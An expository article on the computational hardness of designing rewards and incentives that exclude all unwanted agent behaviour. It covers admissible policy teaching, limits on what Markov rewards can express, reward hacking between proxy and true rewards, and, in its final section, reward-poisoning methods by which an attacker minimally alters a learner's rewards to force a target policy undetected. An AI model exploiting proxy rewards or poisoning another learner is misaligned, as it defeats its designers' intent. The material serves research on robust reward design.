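# The computational hardness of designing incentives that rule out every unwanted behaviour

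## The design problem and what makes a problem computationally hard

Incentive design means choosing rewards, payments or rules that lead a self-interested agent to behave as someone else wants. Economists study it for employers and workers or for auctioneers and bidders, and computer scientists study it for software agents, including ones that learn from rewards. The designer (contract theorists say "principal") sets the incentives, and the agent chooses its behaviour in response. Often the designer only wants to make good behaviour attractive, but a stricter aim is to leave no unwanted behaviour worth choosing. Whether anyone can compute incentives that meet the stricter aim, within a reasonable budget and time, depends on details that look minor.

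A delivery robot starts every trip at a depot and can take one of three routes. A shortcut through a private garden earns it 10 per trip, the road earns 7 and the canal path earns 4. The designer forbids the garden route but cannot block it, and can only change the three rewards. Doing so incurs a penalty equal to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The robot may settle on any route that earns less than 1 below the best.

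Cutting the garden's reward from 10 to 6 works, and is a change of size 4. Cutting the garden to 8 and raising the road to 9 is a smaller change, of size √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. The designer could instead promote the canal path by setting the garden to 6.5 and the canal to 7.5, but that is a change of size 4.95. The smallest possible change is therefore about 2.83, which anyone can find by hand. The difficulty starts when the robot faces many junctions and each choice affects where it ends up next.

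### States, policies and visits

The usual model of linked choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states (the places where the robot can be), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each state after each action, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a distribution over starting states. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state.

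Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, measure how good a policy is by its discounted value, rescaled by 1 − γ:

$$\rho^{\pi,R} = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The rescaling turns the sum into a weighted average, so a robot that earns 10 at every step has a value of 10, whatever γ is.

A policy's value can also be written in a form that matters more for design. Let μ(s) be the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state s. This is the same weighted average that defines the value, but with a 1 for each step spent in s and a 0 for every other step in place of the rewards. The value is then the sum over states of μ(s) times the reward the policy collects there. Suppose crossing the garden takes two steps, each worth 10, and γ = 0.9. A robot that always takes the shortcut alternates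 between depot and garden, with visit frequencies of about 0.53 and 0.47. Cutting the reward for the first step by 1 lowers that policy's value by only about 0.53. The designer needs a much larger change to get the same effect in a state the robot seldom reaches.

Some states have a visit frequency of zero. A robot that always takes the road still has an instruction for what to do in the flower bed, but it never follows that instruction, so the instruction does no harm. Banihashem and colleagues therefore call a policy admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits.

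A short list of permitted actions can also describe a very large set of policies. In a town with 30 junctions and three exits at each, the designer can specify everything forbidden by marking items on a list of 90 junction-and-exit pairs, but there are 3³⁰ policies, or about 206 trillion. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the list, so they would consider an algorithm that checks the policies one at a time intractable, and it would also be far too slow in practice.

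### Ruling out every bad response

Write x for the incentives, B(x) for the set of all the agent's best (or near-best) responses to them, and G for the set of acceptable behaviours. The designer wants the cheapest x for which B(x) is not empty and

$$B(x) \subseteq G$$

In the version that Banihashem and colleagues study, x is a new reward function, its cost is its distance from the original one, and B(x) contains every deterministic policy whose value is within ε of the best. The same inclusion appears in quite different settings, such as Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation*, where an outsider promises payments to the players of a game. There, B(x) contains every combination of strategies in which no player uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

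Four questions about this problem are easy to run together:

- Does any suitable incentive exist?
- What does the cheapest one cost?
- How long does it take to find?
- Given a proposed incentive, how long does it take to check that it works?

Deciding whether a suitable incentive exists can be much easier than finding a small one. In an MDP with forbidden actions, existence is almost trivial. As long as one admissible policy exists, the designer can put an enormous penalty on every forbidden action, and no near-optimal policy will take one. For the delivery robot, a garden reward of −1,000 works, but it changes the rewards by 1,010 when a change of 2.83 would be enough. The hardness results for this problem are therefore about finding a small change to the rewards, and they don't apply if the designer can make changes of any size.

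The size of the smallest change that works is also distinct from the time needed to find it. The size is a property of the environment, and here it is 2.83 whether or not anyone computes it. Computing time depends on the algorithm, and even a very small change may be very hard to find. Checking whether an incentive works takes three comparisons for the robot at the depot. The check is still quick in a larger MDP with a perfectly optimal agent. The designer computes the optimal values, deletes every action that falls short of them, and looks for a forbidden action that the agent can reach by following the remaining actions. The check is more delicate if the agent is only nearly optimal, because such an agent can spread its mistakes over many states.

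### Why ties matter

Economic models often assume that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, which looks harmless. If the designer sets the rewards for the garden and the road both to 8.5, at a cost of 2.12, a perfectly optimal robot is indifferent between them. Assuming that it picks the road solves the problem, and a tiny bonus for the road would break the tie without that assumption.

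But under this assumption, only one best response has to be acceptable, whereas the designer originally required all of them to be. A flat reward of 7 on all three routes then "solves" the robot problem, and would solve it just as well if the road were forbidden instead of the garden. The flat reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one route over another, so the good behaviour comes entirely from the assumption.

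The designer also cannot always break a tie with a tiny bonus. Suppose that the garden and the road earn the same and that the designer can pay only for a parcel's arrival, not for the route. No payment can then separate the two. If the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, the designer has nothing left to do, but otherwise the problem has no solution. Banihashem and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent may adopt any near-optimal policy, including the one that the designer likes least. The margin ε also covers agents that stop looking once they have found something good enough.

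### Easy problems, hard problems and how to tell them apart

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The robot's own problem is in P. Linear programming quickly finds the best policy, even though there are 206 trillion to choose from.

Linear programming means minimising a linear cost subject to linear inequalities, and it is the main source of good news in this field. Say that the designer decides in advance that the robot must take the road, and pays for the plain sum of the changes. The requirements are "road at least 1 above garden" and "road at least 1 above canal". Both are linear, so the cheapest solution is a linear program. (With the squared cost used above it becomes a convex quadratic program, which fast algorithms also solve.)

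To exclude only the garden, the designer must make either the road *or* the canal beat it by 1. No linear inequality expresses that "or". At a single depot, the designer can solve the problem once for each permitted route and keep the cheaper answer. With 30 junctions and two permitted exits at each, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. That number doesn't prove the problem hard, since the robot's own problem also has a huge number of candidates and is easy. But any difficulty probably comes from having to choose among the permitted exits at every junction.

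NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

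Theorists compare problems by reductions, which are fast translations of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, swapping friendship and non-friendship throughout a network turns the search for 300 mutual friends into a search for 300 mutual strangers, so a fast algorithm for finding strangers would also find friends. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Theorists can therefore prove a design problem NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm start from the strangers problem. They translate any network into a task of choosing rules for two agents, in which good enough rules exist exactly when the network contains the required number of mutual strangers.

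The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short proof. "Does every near-best policy stay out of the garden?" is a question of this type, because a single near-best policy that goes through the garden proves the answer is "no". Finding such a policy may take a long search, but computing its value is then routine.

The full design question nests one search inside the other: *is there* a reward change with a cost of at most 3 such that, *for all* policies, the policy is either admissible or clearly worse than the best? Questions of the form "there is an x such that for all y" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts from P, NP and coNP. They appear harder than NP because there is no obvious quick way to prove that even a correct x works. But if a fast algorithm handles the "for all"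 part, as it does for a perfectly optimal agent in an MDP, the question is in NP. This is a practical reason to keep the time needed to find an incentive separate from the time needed to check it.

A designer who can't find the cheapest incentive might settle for a fairly cheap one. An algorithm has an approximation factor of 2 if its answer never costs more than twice the minimum. For the robot, the plain fine of 4 is at most 1.42 times the minimum. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts the case of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities whose distances obey the triangle inequality. Christofides and Serdyukov independently found an algorithm with factor 1.5 in 1976, and the first improvement, in 2020, lowered the factor by 1/10³⁶.

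An approximation scheme is better still, because the user can name any error, say 1%, and get an answer that close to the best in polynomial time. One exists for the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Rounding the values to a coarse grid makes the problem easy to solve and loses little value. Inapproximability results, by contrast, prove that even getting within a stated factor of the best answer is NP-hard. Banihashem and colleagues proved one for their reward design problem, so accepting a slightly worse answer doesn't make that problem easy.

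### What "hard" leaves open

All these hardness results assume that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. If the two were equal, every problem in NP and at the second level of the hierarchy would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, was confident that they differ but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the question. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists have regarded this counterpart as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

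NP-hard also does not mean that the running time must grow exponentially. Many researchers used to assume something close to that, called the exponential-time hypothesis. It says that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables and three-variable clauses can be made true takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm runs faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, but is still far from polynomial and gives nothing new for many other NP-complete problems. It has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Hardness results that need only P ≠ NP are unaffected. Any result in incentive design that assumed the stronger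 hypothesis now has a false premise, though its conclusion might still be true.

The more important limit for a designer is that NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a fast algorithm that succeeds on *every* town and every list of forbidden exits. But the designer has only one town, and its structure may make the problem easy, or a general-purpose solver may happen to work on it. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that a proof of NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up, because current tools solve or closely approximate many of the instances that come up in practice. Whether this is also true of reward design is an empirical question.

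### Three lines of research

In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer works out rules tailored to a particular group of agents with private preferences. They found that the task is NP-complete if the rules must be deterministic, but that linear programming can solve it if the rules may use chance. In work from 2003 and 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz studied an outside designer who cannot change a game's rules and can only promise extra payments. They derived a simple formula for the price of a single chosen outcome, and proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given budget is enough for a set of acceptable outcomes.

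The third line, policy teaching, began with MDPs in which an interested party adds limited rewards to steer an agent. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) showed that finding the inducible policy that serves this party best is NP-hard. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) fixed the desired policy in advance and showed that the problem can then be solved with a linear program if the agent's own rewards are known.

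## When a reward function can separate wanted from unwanted policies

A designer who can change rewards freely and knows one admissible policy can construct a suitable reward function without solving a linear program. The agent receives a reward of t whenever it takes that policy's action in a state the policy visits, and zero otherwise. Banihashem and colleagues use this reward function to show that their design problem has a solution whenever at least one admissible policy exists.

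The proof takes a few lines. Call the chosen policy π. It collects t at every step, so its value is t. Now take any deterministic policy π′ that is not admissible. It must visit some state s and take a forbidden action there. The designer pays nothing for that action, because π either never visits s or does something permitted in it. So π′ earns 0 in s and at most t everywhere else:

$$\rho^{\pi'} \le t - \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,t$$

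The gap is at least μ(s) times t, so the designer can make it as large as necessary by raising t. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a single t is large enough for all of them. If every policy that visits a state does so with a frequency of at least 0.01, and the margin ε is 1, then t = 100 is enough.

The argument assumes deterministic policies. An agent that takes the forbidden action once in a million visits loses almost no reward, so stochastic policies are a separate problem.

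### Accepting a whole set of policies

This reward singles out one behaviour and penalises every other, including harmless ones. A designer may instead want to accept several policies and rule out the rest. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies when this is possible. In its setup, the designer names a set of acceptable deterministic policies, and the reward must be Markov. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state).

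They define success in two ways. Write V(π) for the discounted value of policy π from the start state.

- In the *equal* version, all acceptable policies have the same value, and every other policy has a lower one.
- In the *range* version, acceptable policies may differ in value, but the worst of them must still beat the best unacceptable one.

A reward that succeeds in the equal version also succeeds in the range version, but for some sets of acceptable policies neither version has a solution. For example, suppose an agent alternates between a left state and a right state whatever it does, and picks action 1 or action 2 in each. π₁₂ is the policy that picks action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the other policies are named the same way. The designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not. Logicians call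 this pattern "exclusive or" (XOR).

The choice on the left adds a fixed amount to the value, whatever the agent does on the right, and vice versa. Both pairs of policies use each action once in each state, so

$$V(\pi_{12})+V(\pi_{21})=V(\pi_{11})+V(\pi_{22})$$

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward can express this task in either version. Abel and colleagues point out that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help.

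The two versions give different results if the designer rejects only π₂₂. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 solves the range version, since π₂₂ earns nothing and the others earn something. The equal version has no solution, because giving the three acceptable policies the same value forces π₂₂ to have it too. Of the 15 non-empty sets of policies the designer could choose in this environment, nine are expressible in the equal version and 13 in the range version. The two sets that neither version can express are XOR and its mirror image, {π₁₁, π₂₂}.

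Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal policies of some reward. A set qualifies if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that always stay on the list. Given such a list, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, so an action that is best in a state stays best whatever the agent does elsewhere. (If some policies never visit some states, only the actions in visited states count.) The instruction "always go in the same direction" fails this test, because a policy that goes north in one place and east in another uses only actions that some acceptable policy uses. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability"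 also fails, because always playing rock would also be optimal under any reward that makes the mixture optimal.

Banihashem and colleagues' admissible policies pass the test, so the reward of 0 and −1 makes all of them optimal and every other deterministic policy strictly worse.

A designer who needs something like XOR can sometimes redefine the states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing new states resolves the counterexample. For instance, if the state also records the agent's last action, the designer can reward the agent for choosing a different one this time. The limit that Abel and colleagues found therefore applies to rewards for a given description of the environment.

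### The linear program and the fringe

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It first computes a visitation vector, ρ, for each relevant policy, with one entry for each pair of state and action. If the policy takes action a in state s, the entry is μ(s)/(1 − γ), where μ(s) is the visit frequency introduced earlier. Otherwise, the entry is 0. The policy's value is R · ρ, the sum of each reward multiplied by the matching entry, so every comparison between two policies is linear in the unknown rewards.

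The obvious linear program would compare each acceptable policy with every unacceptable one, and there may be trillions of these. The algorithm compares them only with the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. For the equal version, it picks one acceptable policy g₀ as a reference and solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } & m\\
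\text{subject to } & R\cdot\rho_g = R\cdot\rho_{g_0} && \text{for every acceptable } g\\
& R\cdot\rho_f + m \le R\cdot\rho_{g_0} && \text{for every } f \text{ in the fringe}\\
& -1\le R(s,a)\le 1
\end{aligned}$$

The last line only sets the scale, since otherwise doubling all the rewards would double m. If the largest m is positive, R is a solution, and if it is 0, no reward function works. For the range version, the program drops the equalities and compares every acceptable policy with every policy in the fringe.

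The fringe is enough because, by a standard fact about MDPs, the agent can go from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. If a reward satisfied the program but some optimal policy were unacceptable, a path of such changes would lead from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable optimal one. The first unacceptable policy on the path would be in the fringe, and its value would be at least that of the acceptable policy just before it. The program rules this out, so every optimal policy is acceptable.

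Now suppose we follow a path from any unacceptable policy to an optimum. The path must enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it does so is in the fringe. Every acceptable policy is strictly better than this fringe policy, which is at least as good as the starting policy. So every acceptable policy is also strictly better than the starting policy, even though the program never compared them.

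Each policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. (Abel and colleagues' bound on the fringe omits the number of states, but the corrected bound is still polynomial.) In the town with 30 junctions, a designer who accepts a single policy needs at most 60 comparisons, instead of about 206 trillion.

The running time is polynomial in the length of the *explicit list of acceptable policies*, which can be enormous. If the designer permits two exits at each of the 30 junctions, the list has more than a billion entries. In that case the designer can ignore the algorithm and use the reward of 0 and −1. A rule such as "use toll roads at no more than five junctions" also takes one line to state and covers a huge number of policies, but it is not a list of permitted actions. The theorem doesn't imply that a fast algorithm exists for sets described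 in this way.

To see how often a reward exists, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. They used environments with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and sets of two policies, except when they varied one of these features. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The range version succeeded more often than the equal version. Success became rarer as the sets grew and as their policies became less alike, which is expected if an acceptable set must include every mixture of its members' choices. The results show that inexpressible sets are not confined to contrived examples, but they are weaker evidence about the tasks designers care about, which are not random sets of policies.

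They also tested whether an agent would learn from a reward designed in this way. The agent moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The designer accepted only two policies, both so cautious that the agent relied on slips to make progress when it was next to the fire. Over 50 runs, the agent quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

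### Rewards with only a few values

The linear program may return a reward such as 0.3718, but some designers can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Abel and colleagues prove that finding a suitable reward function is NP-hard in one such case. In their problem, each reward is 0 or 1 and depends only on the state the agent reaches next, and the designer supplies a list of comparisons between policies, such as "π must be worth less than π′".

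The hardness proof is a reduction from monotone 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains three variables and is either positive, requiring at least one of them to be true, or negative, requiring at least one to be false.

The translated environment has a single decision. Each action leads to one of several final states at random, so the value of an action is the average reward of the states it can lead to. The construction then goes as follows:

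1. Two actions lead with certainty to two special states. The designer requires the first action to be worth less than the second, so the first state must have reward 0 and the second reward 1.
2. Each variable has its own final state, where a reward of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false".
3. For each positive clause, an action leads to the states of its three variables with equal probability. The designer requires this action to be worth more than 0, so at least one variable must be true.
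4. For each negative clause, a similar action must be worth less than 1, so at least one variable must be false.

A suitable reward exists exactly when the clauses have a satisfying assignment. (The published proof sends the actions in step 4 to extra states that stand for the negated variables, which reverses the condition. Using the variables' own states repairs it.)

The difficulty comes from having to choose a reward of 0 or 1 for each state, not from an exponentially long list of policies, since there is only one policy here for each action. If any reward between 0 and 1 were allowed, the designer could assign one half to every state except the two special ones, and every comparison would hold.

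If rewards can depend on actions, two values are always enough for the equal version for acceptable sets, because Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 and −1 works whenever any reward does. The previous result therefore does not carry over to this case.

### One reward for several environments

A designer may not know which environment the agent will face. For a finite list of possible environments with the same states and actions, Abel and colleagues put the constraints for all of them into one linear program. Solving it gives a reward that works in every environment on the list, if one exists.

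But a task can be expressible in each environment separately and not in all of them with a single reward function. In their example, the agent starts in one of two rooms at random, and should choose action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so the reward should favour the first room. In the other, the meanings are swapped, so the reward should favour the second room. No reward that depends only on the room can produce the right behaviour in both environments.

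This proof relies on the reward not depending on actions. A designer who can reward action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second can solve both environments with one reward function. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions. Such conflicts could arise when a list of comparisons includes ties, because a tie between two policies can fix the ratio between two rewards. The right ratio depends on how often the agent visits each state, which varies between environments.

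### Several rewards with minimum levels

XOR becomes expressible if the designer can use more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent several reward functions and a minimum value for each. A policy is acceptable if it reaches the minimum on every reward function.

For XOR, Miura uses two rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 earns 0 on both, while action 2 earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. A policy's value must be at least 2 under the first reward and at least −8 under the second. In the alternating environment, the values under the first reward are 0 for π₁₁, about 4.7 for π₁₂, about 5.3 for π₂₁ and 10 for π₂₂. The values under the second reward are the negatives of these, so the two minimums require the value under the first reward to lie between 2 and 8. Only π₁₂ and π₂₁ satisfy this, because they use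 action 2 some of the time but not always.

Each policy's visitation vector is a point, and a reward with a minimum level defines a flat boundary with the permitted policies on one side. In general, one boundary can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when the convex hull of the acceptable points (the smallest convex shape that contains them) doesn't touch the convex hull of the unacceptable points. In XOR, the two hulls intersect because the midpoint between π₁₂ and π₂₁ is also the midpoint between π₁₁ and π₂₂.

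Several boundaries can separate the policies if no unacceptable point lies inside the convex hull of the acceptable ones. Deterministic policies meet this condition unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one behave identically, because their points are corners of the space of possible visitation vectors, and a corner can't lie between other points.

Several rewards together can express every sensible set of deterministic policies, but Miura's construction may need one reward for each unacceptable policy, and there can be exponentially many such policies. Miura gives no algorithm for finding a small set of rewards and leaves the complexity of that problem open. The approach also requires an agent that meets minimum reward levels instead of maximising a total. The designer can't generally avoid this by merging the rewards into one. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can rank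 all policies in the same way as a combination of several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking.

### Ranking all policies correctly

So far the designer has only needed the acceptable policies to earn the highest reward. But an agent follows many other policies while it learns, and it may never reach the best one. A more cautious designer might therefore require that a change of policy that raises the reward given to the agent, called the proxy, never lowers the designer's true reward.

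Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward does not count as an opposite order, so a trivial reward, which gives all policies the same value, is unhackable with any other. Two equivalent rewards, which rank all policies identically, are also unhackable.

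Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is deterministic. It becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Always cleaning just the attic then earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten, earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

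Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The main reason is that value is linear in the visitation vector. An agent that takes every action with positive probability can shift its visit frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Each reward has a direction in which value rises fastest. Unless these directions are the same, some small shift raises one value and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. If they are the same, the two rewards rank all policies identically and are therefore equivalent.

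The argument needs only a small region of policies in which the agent can vary all its probabilities a little. Restricting attention to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to designers who have the right reward but the wrong model of the environment. Under two different sets of transition probabilities, some pair of stochastic policies is ranked in opposite ways, unless the two sets give the same ranking of all policies or one of them makes all policies equally good. The argument compares how the two values change as the policy changes, and doesn't assume that value is linear in whatever the designer got wrong. These reversals are limited in size, however. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, total value can be as high as 10. If the model's transition probabilities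 are off by at most 0.001 in total variation distance, no policy can be better than another by more than 0.1 under the model and worse by more than 0.1 in the real environment.

Skalse and colleagues show that for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the original reward into its exact opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that makes some policies equal but reverses none.

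*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visitation vectors must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the first tie between them makes the reward trivial. The positive result is also of limited use to a designer, because the construction starts from the true reward, and a designer who had that reward could use it directly.

Unhackability is a much stronger requirement than ruling out unwanted behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's trips are worth 7 to the designer by road, 4 by canal and −100 through the garden, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the road and 0 for the other two. This proxy is hackable because it ranks a robot that takes the road once in ten trips and the garden otherwise above one that always takes the canal. But a robot that chooses the best deterministic policy under the proxy will take the road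 every time, as the designer wants. The impossibility theorem matters for agents that may stop anywhere during learning, and it doesn't contradict the simple construction at the start of this section.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy picks one of the three routes at random, the road-only proxy is not hackable, because always taking the road is worth 7 per trip and a random route averages about −30.

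## Forcing one chosen policy by changing rewards

A designer who wants one particular policy can use standard optimisation software to compute the smallest change to the rewards that makes the agent follow it. The previous section's reward of t for following a chosen policy also works, but it is set without regard to the agent's original rewards and may be a far larger change than necessary.

Researchers have studied this problem as policy teaching and as reward poisoning. In policy teaching, a well-meaning designer adds incentives and wants to keep them small. In reward poisoning, an attacker tampers with the rewards an agent learns from and wants to avoid detection. The designer and the attacker both look for the reward function closest to the original under which a target policy beats every other policy by some margin, so most of the theory applies to both settings.

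### The convex programme

The Q-value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward an agent gets if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use Q-values to state the problem for an agent that learns from a fixed batch of recorded rewards. Write R̄ for the original rewards, π† for the target policy and m for the required margin. If the batch records each action once in each state, the attacker solves

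$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } & \lVert R-\bar R\rVert\\
\text{subject to } & Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s')) && \text{for all } s,a\\
& Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+m && \text{for all } s \text{ and } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)
\end{aligned}$$

The equations in the second line are the Bellman equations, which define a Q-value as the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the agent's next action. For an agent that maximises reward, they normally contain the largest Q-value in the next state. That maximum is not linear, because the rewards determine which action attains it. Here the target policy determines the next action, and the inequalities in the third line ensure that this action is the best one, so every constraint is linear in the unknowns R and Q. The usual measures of cost are convex, so a solution that no small adjustment can improve is also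 the best overall, and standard solvers find it quickly.

A solution always exists. Every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the attacker can start from any table with the required margins and derive the rewards from it.

Ma and colleagues' smallest example has two states, A and B, and two actions, staying and moving to the other state. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to always stay, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The attacker wants the agent to move every time, with a margin of 1.

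The two states are symmetric, so some optimal solution treats them alike. Let x be the new reward for staying and y the new reward for moving. Both states then have equal value, so only the immediate reward matters and the constraints reduce to y ≥ x + 1. The original rewards are x = 1 and y = 0, and the closest point that satisfies the constraint is x = 0 and y = 1. Four rewards change by 1 each, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards is √4 = 2. Under the new rewards, moving has a Q-value of 10 and staying has 9.

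### Why one change at a time is enough

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) instead requires the target policy's value to exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε. As with the fringe in the previous section, it is enough to compare the target with its *neighbours*, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state.

Unlike the fringe argument, their proof also has to preserve the margin. It assumes that every policy visits every state.

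1. Suppose the target beats every neighbour by at least ε. No one-state change improves it, so it is optimal.
2. Take any policy π that differs from the target in several states. The target's lead over π is a weighted sum, over those states, of what π would gain by switching to the target's action there. All the weights are positive.
3. If every switch lost value, the sum would be negative and π would beat the target, which is impossible. So π can switch to the target's action in at least one state without losing value.
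4. Repeating this removes the differences one by one and never lowers the value. The last policy before the target is a neighbour, which the target beats by at least ε. The target therefore beats π by at least ε too.

The margin in value equals the margin in Q-values multiplied by how often the neighbour visits the state where it deviates. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A reaches B after one step, so the target beats "stay in A" by 1 but "stay in B" by only 0.9. The visit frequencies don't depend on the rewards, so the constraints stay linear.

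### What it costs

Ma and colleagues bound the cost before anyone solves the programme. For each state, take the best rival action's original Q-value, subtract the target action's and add the margin m. Let D be the largest result, or 0 if all of them are negative. If the cost is the largest change to any single reward, then

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,D\;\le\;\text{cost}\;\le\;\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,D$$

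The lower bound holds because changing every reward by at most δ moves a Q-value by at most δ/(1 − γ), and two Q-values must move by a total of D. For the upper bound, the attacker can raise the Q-value of every target action by D/2 and lower all the others by D/2. Converting the resulting Q-values back into rewards changes each reward by at most (1 + γ)D/2.

In the two-state example, D is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9. The true cost is 1. The upper bound is 19 times the lower one at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99, so the bounds give only a rough idea of the cost for far-sighted agents.

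Both bounds scale with the target's disadvantage, not with the overall size of the rewards, so a small change in rewards is enough to force a policy that is almost as good as the best one. In one of Ma and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent originally preferred a nearby goal worth 1 to a distant goal worth 2. Redirecting it to the distant goal took a change of size 0.38 to a reward vector of size 11.09. In another, making the agent follow a different route to the same goal took a change of size 2.64 to a reward vector of size 21.61.

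### Teaching with limited bonuses

A teacher often has fewer options than an attacker who can rewrite any reward. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers a designer who can only add non-negative bonuses to states, and must limit the total discounted bonus the agent collects under the target policy. For a known target policy, these restrictions are also linear, so a linear program finds suitable bonuses with the smallest total or shows that none exist.

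Sometimes no change to the rewards can force the chosen policy, even with an unlimited budget. If rewards depend only on the state, they cannot make the agent in the two-state example strictly prefer to move every time. It would leave A only if B were worth more and leave B only if A were worth more, and both cannot be true. Zhang and Parkes point out that "always stay" fails in the same way, and that rewards for state-action pairs remove the problem.

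They also drop the assumption that the designer knows the agent's own rewards. The designer guesses a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour so far, then computes and offers bonuses that would induce the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent adopts another policy, the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour adds linear constraints on the true rewards that usually eliminate other guesses too. After finitely many rounds, the process either induces the target policy or shows that no permitted bonuses can. In the 2009 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

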